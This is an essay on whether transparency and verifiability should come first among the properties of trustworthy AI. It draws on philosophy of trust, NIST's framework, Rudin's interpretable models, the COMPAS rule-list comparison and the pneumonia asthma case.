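# Transparency and verifiability as the basis for trusting AI systems

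## What it means to trust an AI system, and why many are black boxes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to read medical scans, score loan applications, steer cars and write software, and each time someone has to decide whether to act on the system's output. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators discuss that decision under the heading of trustworthy AI. They largely agree on the properties they want, such as accuracy, safety, security, privacy and fairness, but disagree about which should come first. One widespread position, called the priority claim here, holds that transparency and verifiability come before the rest, because other assurances about a system are worth little unless people can inspect its workings and check its results.

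Many AI systems are black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but they cannot see, or cannot understand, what happens in between.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital equips its wards with alarm software that the supplier built from the records of past patients. Every fifteen minutes, the software uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and latest blood results to compute the probability that the patient will need intensive care within twelve hours. If the probability is above a threshold, it pages a nurse. One night, a nurse is with one patient when her pager shows another patient's name and the figure 0.81. She has to decide whether to leave the patient she is with.

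### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further ingredient, a distinction that everyday speech doesn't make when we say a nurse trusts an alarm. Annette Baier's example, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes up, is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. They relied on him without trusting him, because if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

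In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley distinguishes trust from reliance by comparing a thief who counts on a homeowner leaving at nine every Monday with a chronically ill man who counts on the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts. Philosophers explain this difference in several ways. For Russell Hardin, trust includes the belief that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. Baier and Karen Jones treat goodwill as central. On another account, I rely on you when I predict what you will do and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. Software meets none of these conditions. It has no motives, and if an alarm misses a dying patient, people will blame the supplier, the clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy,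 and would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", including in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which list explicability among their principles.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes an unresolved debate in which some philosophers call talk of trusting an artefact a category mistake. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that the norms that come with an artefact's functions are something like obligations. On this view, an alarm that does what alarms are for could be trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* rejects this argument, saying that a tool has no commitments to honour.

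Engineers use a thinner notion of trust that does not involve goodwill. *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and trustworthiness as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The practical debate about AI uses this thinner sense, in which a trustworthy system is one that deserves people's trust, whether or not they trust it.

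I don't think the philosophers' dispute over the word "trust" matters much here, because the nurse needs to know what entitles her to act on the pager even if we call it "reliance". The distinction between well-grounded and justified trust matters more to her. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) draws this distinction from the philosophical literature. Trust is well-grounded when it matches how good the system is, and justified when it rests on evidence. A nurse who follows an excellent alarm on a hunch has well-grounded trust without justification. A colleague who has read favourable performance reports about an alarm that has since gone wrong has justified trust that is no longer well-grounded. The priority claim is mainly about justification, since it concerns what people must be able to see before they have good reason to rely on a system.

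### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information technology, distinguished three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is the reader's lack of skill, because reading and writing code is specialist work. The third is the mismatch between how machine-learning algorithms process data and how people reason.

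The ward alarm can be opaque in all of these ways at once. The supplier may keep the software and the training records as trade secrets. If the hospital wins access to them in court, the nurse still won't understand them, because she does not read code. An expert hired by the hospital can read the code but may still be unable to explain why this patient scored 0.81. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes the same point about a system's own creators, who can have the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets and still find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision. This matters in court because an injured person may have to prove what caused the harm.

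Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, an idea that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to the governance of AI. A disclosure law can end secrecy, though secrecy is sometimes useful, since a bank that publishes its fraud checks helps fraudsters. Training or expert help can address a lack of skill. None of these remedies makes the model itself less complex. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses two broader categories, "accidental" opacity, which comes from poor documentation, bad interfaces or institutional secrecy, and opacity "per se", which is inherent in the model. It recommends reducing the first and managing the second through institutions. However, the boundary between the two depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*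 (2026) observes that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to the soldier who has to use it.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave opacity its standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Carlos Zednik applies this definition to AI and stresses that opacity depends on the person, so an alarm can be less opaque to its engineer than to a nurse who uses it. Zednik also notes that "impossible" has a practical meaning here, set by a person's limited time, money and computing power.

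The weak spot is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, shows this with a dilemma about computer simulations. If we divide the computation into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into billions of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Scientists use instruments every day without knowing much about how they work inside. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed instead that a process is opaque when people cannot survey the steps that justify its result, which in practice means they cannot check it by hand. Beisbart finds this clearer but still too narrow, since a person might check a result and not understand it. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition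 seems the most useful for AI, because it allows for degrees of opacity and describes what the nurse lacks.

### Why a neural network has no rule to read

Hospitals can also use a paper chart to predict which patients will deteriorate. A chart might add three points for a pulse above 130 and two for low blood pressure, with staff calling a doctor when the total reaches seven. Anyone can read that rule, follow it, and object that it scores an athlete's slow pulse wrongly.

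Suppose the alarm is instead a small neural network, made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a "weight", adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. With 100 measurements per patient, two layers of 500 units and one final output, the network has 100 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 500 = 300,500 weights. No engineer chose any of them. They start as random values. The training program runs a small batch of past patients through the network, compares its predictions with what happened to those patients, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times, and the result is a file of numbers.

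Anyone with the file could work out one score by hand using simple arithmetic, in about 835 hours at ten seconds per multiplication. They would get 0.81 again and have no better idea why. No single line in the file covers pulse. The pulse reading goes into 500 units at once, mixed with 99 other measurements, and the effect of any one weight depends on the weights in later layers. Even a unit's position in its layer has no meaning, because an engineer can reorder the units along with their connections without changing the output. Ten units alone can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Retraining from another random start would give a different file, possibly with much the same accuracy.

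Many AI systems are hard to understand in large part because they are so big. A single unit of a neural network is easy to understand, and so is a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions. But no one could understand a tree with a million branches, even if every branch were in plain language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, all you would have is "a mountain of computer tape", and you would not find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, and for many of the simulations Humphreys discusses, someone had written down the equations. By contrast, nobody wrote the alarm's rule, and researchers who want to describe what it computes also have to find the concepts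 to describe it with.

### Words for looking inside and for checking

A system is transparent to the extent that people who have to judge it can get information about how it works, how it was built and how it is used. A supplier who publishes the alarm's error rates and the sources of its training records makes the alarm more transparent, but the network inside it remains just as hard to understand. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the computation inside a model. The paper chart is highly interpretable, and the network is barely interpretable. The research field that tries to increase interpretability is also called interpretability. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output, produced afterwards by the model itself or by a separate method. For example, the nurse's screen might add "main factors: rising breathing rate, falling blood pressure", which could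 be plausible and still misdescribe the computation.

A claim is verifiable if someone other than the person who makes it can check it. Engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that a system meets its written specification, for instance that an alarm sends a page within thirty seconds of a reading crossing the threshold. Validation is evidence that the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. An alarm that meets its specification but pages so often that the night staff mute it passes verification but fails validation.

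How much an outsider can check depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the hospital's auditor can only feed in patient records and see the scores. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that pass between units as the network processes a patient's record. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data and development records, from which the auditor can learn where the training patients came from, which tests failed and what the supplier changed afterwards. An auditor may have outside-the-box access without seeing the weights. How much access auditors need is disputed.

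### Seven characteristics and their order

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn up one of the best-known lists of what trustworthiness involves. It belongs to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The relevant chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so;
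- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means for them;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity;
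- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST uses "explainability" to mean a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which is close to what most researchers call interpretability. It uses "interpretability" to mean the meaning of an output in its context of use.

In NIST's diagram of these characteristics, "valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" stands upright beside the others because it relates to all of them. Explainability has no special position. NIST therefore does not put transparency first, and an alarm that predicts badly is not trustworthy, however open its supplier is. An accurate but opaque alarm also falls short, because NIST calls systems that are "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable" undesirable and describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest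 characteristic. NIST also warns of trade-offs, for example between interpretability and privacy, and leaves organisations to settle them by context.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was still being revised in August 2026, according to a notice in its online edition. A White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns the order of the characteristics, though the passage on fairness is the most closely related to the subjects being removed. In August 2026 NIST also released a draft on testing methods, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment until October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

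### Three readings of the priority claim

People who say that transparency and verifiability come first can mean different things, and an argument that refutes one version of the claim may not refute another.

On the evidential reading, nobody without access to a system can tell whether it has the other properties. Suppose the doctors in the alarm's training records ordered a lactate test, a blood test for patients in trouble, mostly when they were already worried. The alarm would then have learned to give weight to the mere fact that someone had ordered the test. It would score well on old records but be of little use on the ward, because it would page the nurse about patients whose doctor was already at the bedside. An auditor with the list of inputs and the training data might suspect this within an afternoon, while one with only the scores would have to think of the right experiment.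 The hospital could also test the alarm without seeing inside it, by running it silently for six months and counting how often it flags a deteriorating patient before the doctors do. NIST accordingly makes a weaker claim than "nobody can tell": a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. How difficult is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the level of access. In the lactate case, the documents reveal the fault, but the weights might not.

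The constitutive reading goes further and makes openness part of what trustworthiness is. On this view, an opaque alarm does not deserve trust even if the silent trial succeeds completely, because the nurse cannot weigh its reasons against her own and the patient's family cannot contest them. A good trial result does not rebut this claim, which is about what people are owed and what "trustworthiness" means. The ISO definition partly supports the constitutive reading by including "in a verifiable way" in the meaning of trustworthiness. But six months of counted outcomes are verifiable too, so the definition favours checkable results without requiring a readable network. Hatherley would reject the constitutive reading on the grounds that openness is not enough for trust, since it cannot give software goodwill.

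On the procedural reading, the hospital and its supplier should set up logs, documentation and access for auditors before they turn to fairness, security and the rest. The best reason for this order is that missing records can't be recovered later. If the supplier never noted which hospitals its training patients came from, a later fairness audit can't use that information. However, NIST advises starting on safety as early as possible too, in planning and design, and a hospital could spend a year documenting an alarm that a short trial would have shown to be useless. Still, even someone who judges a system only by its outcomes has a reason to begin with the logs, because the outcomes can't be counted without them.

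## The view that transparency comes first

### A condition for other principles

People who put transparency first often value it only as a means to something else. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) call it a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, meaning that it helps or hinders people in acting on the principles they hold. An operating system that announces new e-mail discloses information without ethical consequence. Disclosure matters ethically when a principle depends on it. Shareholders cannot hold managers to account for conduct they know nothing about, and a patient cannot give informed consent to a treatment that nobody has described. Privacy limits who may see information, but disclosure can serve it too, for instance when a consent form tells patients who will read their records.

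Disclosure can also do damage. The energy company Enron published financial figures that were easy to follow but untrue. Turilli and Floridi therefore reject full disclosure as a general policy and want organisations to decide case by case what to disclose. Their most useful demand is that anyone who publishes information also explain how they produced it, because a financial statement means little to readers who don't know how the accountants collected and interpreted the figures. They apply this to organisations in which software does part of the work. If the supplier of the ward alarm says the alarm catches 90 per cent of deteriorating patients, the hospital also needs to know which patients the supplier counted and who decided that a patient had deteriorated.

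Floridi later chaired AI4People, a European group that drew up recommendations on AI for policymakers. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared 47 principles from six published sets of AI principles. Most fitted under the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. The group added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They argued that it was needed because a small number of people design a technology that changes everyone's lives, and hardly anyone else can understand how it works.

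On this account, explicability supports each of the other four principles. People have to understand what good or harm AI is doing before they can promote or prevent it. They can only decide sensibly whether to hand over a decision if they know how the system would act in their place. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it happened. These needs call for different kinds of understanding. A hospital can learn what good an alarm does by counting the patients it helps, and how it would act by watching it run. Only explaining why something went wrong clearly requires examining how the alarm works internally.

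In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its guidelines for trustworthy AI, beside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. The group then derived seven requirements, of which transparency is one. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, describe its three parts:

- traceability: developers document the data, the labelling and the algorithms behind a system's decisions;
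- explainability: people can understand those decisions, and can demand an explanation when a system significantly affects their lives;
- communication: users know that they are dealing with an AI system, and know how well it performs and where its limits lie.

A supplier could satisfy the demands for traceability and communication with a network that nobody can interpret. The guidelines also list transparency alongside safety, privacy and the other requirements without ranking it above them. So they give less support to the view that transparency comes first than its holders sometimes suggest.

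### Trust that depends on how and why

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, makes the stronger claim that transparency is a necessary condition of trust. On his account, one person trusts another with a task only if she has good reason to believe that the other is competent and would act on her behalf. In his example, an investor committed to fighting climate change feels betrayed when her broker earns her a good return by knowingly buying shares in coal power. In a moral relationship, how and why someone does a thing matter as much as whether they do it, and the investor cannot judge either without knowing the broker's methods.

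Von Eschenbach applies this to deep neural networks. One of them, Deep Patient, used twelve years of records from 700,000 patients to predict later illness better than simpler algorithms could. The researchers could not say how it reached its predictions, so they could not tell a patient which factors were contributing to the illness. In his terms, people may judge such a system reliable, but they have no evidence that it works in a way consistent with their interests.

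He asks for the reason behind a particular decision, at a level the patient can follow, rather than a complete view of the machinery. Patients can trust a doctor without inspecting her neurons or knowing all the biomedical science behind a prescription. This is a good answer to the complaint that the transparency view holds machines to a higher standard than people.

The argument is weaker where it moves from the broker to the software, because an alarm, unlike a broker, has no good or bad motives. For software, "acting on my behalf" can only mean that the system's method and results respect people's interests, and outsiders can sometimes check that without seeing inside. They did so in von Eschenbach's own example, COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, but reporters at the news organisation ProPublica used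 court records to compare its scores with what defendants later did. They found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Thomas J. Mitchell, in a later article in the same journal, argues more generally that opacity alone should not rule out trust, but he leaves other objections to trusting AI open.

Von Eschenbach also softens his conclusion. He considers current methods of explaining AI promising, but limited in how much they clarify such systems for most people, so he looks at the "socio-technical system" around the software. A patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts a technician, and the technician can presumably understand the explanation. On this view, transparency is still necessary, but only for someone in the chain, and the patient's trust rests on the people and organisations that connect him to that person.

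### The argument in steps

The shared core of these positions can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety, fairness, accuracy and the other properties of an AI system reach the people who rely on it as claims.
2. A claim deserves belief only so far as someone other than the claimant can check it.
3. Checking requires access, either to the system's workings or to its outcomes.
4. Therefore access comes before the other properties.

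The opening premise describes the nurse's position well, since she can't see for herself that the alarm is safe and has only the word of the supplier and the hospital. But their claims don't affect whether it is safe. The argument is therefore about people's grounds for believing that a system has the properties, and it supports the evidential reading of the priority claim, that nobody without access can tell whether a system has them. It gives no reason to think that transparent systems are safer. A hospital could print on its walls a rule that sends home every pneumonia patient who has asthma. The rule would be completely transparent, and patients would die because of it until someone with medical knowledge read it, objected, and had the authority to get it changed.

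The premise about checking should refer to checking by "someone", since the nurse will never audit the alarm herself, just as she never tests the purity of the drugs she gives. If she had to check for herself, almost nothing in a hospital would deserve belief. The premise is more plausible if a competent outsider does the checking and the nurse has reason to trust that outsider. It also allows for degrees, since a claim that outsiders can check only in part may still deserve some belief.

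The premise about access is close to true by definition, because evidence about a system comes from what it is made of and how people made it, or from what it does. Since the premise allows either kind of evidence, it doesn't settle the main dispute. Someone who thinks tested reliability is enough can accept every step of the argument and ask for six months of counted outcomes. Turilli and Floridi's demand still applies to that person, because a test report is itself a claim, and its readers need to know how the testers chose their patients. So even a judgement based purely on outcomes needs openness about the tests, though not a readable network.

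Access has to come first when finding out about a system, but it doesn't follow that access matters more. An alarm needs electricity before it can protect anyone, but that doesn't make electricity more important than safety. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a hospital should choose a closed alarm with excellent trial results or a readable one that misses more patients.

### Models that people can read

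The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that, at least for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models whose workings people can read from the start. She opposes building a black box and explaining it afterward, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself.

Rudin argues for seeing a model's workings partly because outcomes can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality readings from the company BreezoMeter that described the air as ideal for outdoor activity, while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. The mistake was obvious, but outsiders never learned what had caused it. Rudin also points out that people often know something the database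 does not contain. A nurse with a paper chart can see that three of the seven points came from the pulse, and discount them if the patient has just walked back from the bathroom. She could not make that adjustment if she saw only a score of 0.81. Similarly, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

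What counts as readable varies by field. For tables of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, a readable model usually has few terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Scoring systems, rule lists and generalized additive models are common forms.

A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It awards up to three points for the person's arrest record, one of them for having two or more prior arrests. It adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or over. The total gives the risk by a fixed formula:

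risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A man released at 22 with one point for his record scores 2, which gives a risk of 73.1 per cent. A woman released at 45 with no points for her record scores −1, which gives a risk of 11.9 per cent. Doctors have long designed such charts by hand, but a program chose the items and points for this one from data.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The program that builds it looks for the list with the smallest value of

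(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of one more rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS that makes it feasible. It builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest value that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If that is no better than the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list with all its extensions. When nothing remains to examine, the best list is provably the best of its kind on the training data. The proof does not extend to new cases or to other kinds of model.

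A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In a model of death from pneumonia, E[y] is the patient's probability of dying. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A doctor can read the age curve without considering the others, which is impossible in a neural network.

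Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her critics assume that readability reduces accuracy, and by her account so do most reviews of the field. She argues that a given dataset may have many models whose accuracy is close to the best available, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large and its members differ widely, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

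The size of a typical test shows why the set could be large. If a model is right about two times in three, and researchers test it on some 700 people, its measured accuracy will vary by about 1.8 percentage points through chance alone. One such test can't separate models whose true accuracies are a point apart, and there may be a great many of those. Rudin presents the argument as a hypothesis, however. A readable model may exist and still be very hard to find, and the argument is weaker where data are plentiful and outcomes less noisy, because the data then rule out more candidates. Models with equal overall accuracy can also disagree about individuals, so a defendant's rating may depend on which model the developer picked. Rudin counts this variety as an advantage, because experts in the field can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

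### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. The records cover people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014, and the question was whether prosecutors charged them with a new crime within two years. After removing incomplete records, the team had 6,907 people. They divided these into ten parts, built a rule list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In most rounds, the program produced the following list or one equivalent to it:

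- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge;
- otherwise, predict none.

The lists were right in 66.5 per cent of cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, a gap well within the variation between rounds. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, so if clerks mistype one item in a hundred, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

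Neither result is impressive. About 46 per cent of the people in the data faced a new charge, so always predicting no new charge would have been right 54 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the rule list, because the program learned from Broward County records, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys for wider use. The team also reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no.

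COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that secrecy brought no extra accuracy here, but it is little evidence about the effect of complexity. The evidence on complexity comes from eight other methods that the team ran on the data in the same experiment, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are very hard to understand. None of the eight did significantly better or worse than the three rules.

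The rule list did not remove the racial disparity that ProPublica had reported. Like COMPAS, it made more false predictions of reoffending for black defendants than for white defendants, even though it contains no rule about race. The likely reason is easy to see from the list, which uses age and prior offences. The black defendants in these records were younger on average and had an average of 4.4 prior crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can therefore argue about whether a court should use those facts, given how policing affects who acquires a record. With COMPAS, they first had to argue about what was in the formula, because the outcomes revealed the disparity but did not establish its cause. ProPublica had fitted its own statistical model to the COMPAS scores, and race mattered in that model. Rudin objects that this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, since a model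 can closely match another's results using different inputs.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia patients. Hospitals wanted to predict each patient's risk of dying so they could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

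Another team member was testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the researchers raised this with the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma tended to go straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

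*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project then gave up its most accurate models. The team could have repaired the asthma error in the networks, for instance by retraining them without that feature, but they worried about errors they did not know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, and a network might therefore have learned to send them home. The project chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

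A test on held-back records would not have revealed the mistake, and the model would have scored better with it than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients died under intensive care and that 30 per cent would have died at home. The test records come from the same hospitals as the training records, so 5 per cent of the asthmatic patients in them died too. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for these patients has a mean squared error of 0.0475 on them. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 30 per cent, which is the risk that matters when deciding whom to admit, the mean squared error more than doubles, to 0.11. If the hospital then uses the uncorrected model to decide admissions, it sends asthmatic patients home because earlier ones did well in intensive care.

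The records show how often patients die under the care doctors usually give them, but the hospital needs to know how often they would die without it. No amount of extra data from the same hospitals would show that. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, which only wants to predict what will happen under usual care. Whether the asthma rule is an error therefore depends on how the model is used, so validation has to refer to a particular setting.

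Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained a generalized additive model on 46 features, adding terms for ten pairs of features that matter in combination. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time the team could see it as a graph and either delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the team suspected the same cause. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured, presumably because doctors don't order that test for people who look well. The lactate test in the hypothetical ward alarm would mislead in the same way, because the data would reflect a doctor's decision.

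The case is strong evidence that a model can get good results on similar data and still have a dangerous fault. It is less direct evidence for reading the model itself than people often assume, because the team never looked inside the neural networks. They found the error in a different, readable model trained on the same records, and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They could have confirmed this with only black-box access, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two risks. But they first had to know to test asthma, which they learned from the readable rule. Doctors then had to recognise that the rule was dangerous, and they could have missed a false pattern that looked medically sensible, however plainly the model displayed it. Deleting the asthma graph also may not fully fix the model, because related features such as wheezing can carry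 some of the same information.

### How far readable models reach

On tables of meaningful features, the readable models in these studies gave up little or no accuracy.

| Prediction | Readable model | Alternatives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (AUC) | Additive model with pairs: 0.858 | Boosted trees: 0.849; random forest: 0.846 | Caruana and colleagues |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (AUC) | Additive model with pairs: 0.783 | Boosted trees: 0.784; random forest: 0.767 | Caruana and colleagues |
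| New criminal charge within two years (accuracy) | Rule list: 0.665 | COMPAS: 0.660 | Angelino and colleagues |

In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that readable and black-box models performed equally well on the competition's data. She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, but reading the results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved performance much more.

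Still, the trade-off is partly real. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.03 lower than the additive model on hospital readmissions, and 0.09 lower than the neural networks on one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets. Caruana and colleagues write that readable models are often significantly less accurate, and present their method as a way to narrow the gap. Their pneumonia model also lost some readability, since it has 56 graphs, far more than the seven or so items that people can keep in mind. These comparisons all date from 2018 or earlier. Developers have since produced stronger methods for tabular data, including neural networks trained in advance on many datasets, so the older figures can't show how large the gap is today. In 2025, Long and colleagues still listed a possible trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

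Rudin's proposals for regulation do not depend on settling this in general. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task. A hospital buying the ward alarm could ask the supplier for that comparison on its own patients. Under the stricter proposal, transparency decides only between models of equal accuracy, so even this demanding form of the view does not put transparency ahead of accuracy. Rudin expects such ties to be common, and says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

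Rudin's experience is mostly with tables, and the objection that readable models don't extend to images and language is harder to answer. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and the weighted sum of these resemblances is the actual basis of the decision. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from. They are only partly readable, however. A user can see which two heads the network treated as alike, but an ordinary, unreadable neural network still computes the likeness.

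Rudin offers no comparable design for language. A chatbot composes text on any subject using billions of weights, rather than choosing between "arrest" and "no arrest" from a few named features. Her rule against black boxes would not forbid chatbots, because the rule applies only where a readable model does the job equally well, and nobody has built a readable model that converses as well as a chatbot.

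## The view that tested reliability is enough

Rudin's rule leaves open what a hospital should do when no readable model works as well as an opaque one. Some philosophers and legal scholars answer that people may rely on a system if evidence shows it is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. NIST, by contrast, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

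The philosopher Alex John London made the medical case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and nobody is sure why it helps. London thinks doctors were right to prescribe both drugs because patients benefited. He contrasts medicine with structural engineers' work. Engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes at work in a patient, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than a clinical trial.

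Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because they developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

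London argues that an opaque network resembles much of what doctors already rely on, including their own hunches about how a patient's age or other illnesses will alter a drug's effect. A hospital that rejects the more accurate network for a simpler model will miss more diagnoses, so London calls a blanket preference for simplicity a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. That preference matters because an accurate alarm helps nobody if nurses ignore it, but good trial results might change the nurses' minds.

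London's answer to the asthma rule is to validate a model for the exact decision it will inform, because he thinks, like Caruana, that the mistake would have been in how the hospital used the pneumonia networks. London adds that a readable rule can tempt doctors to treat a correlation as a cause. He is right about the nature of the error, but someone still had to notice it, and in that project a readable rule led to the discovery. A trial that used the networks' advice to decide whom to admit could also have revealed the error, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home.

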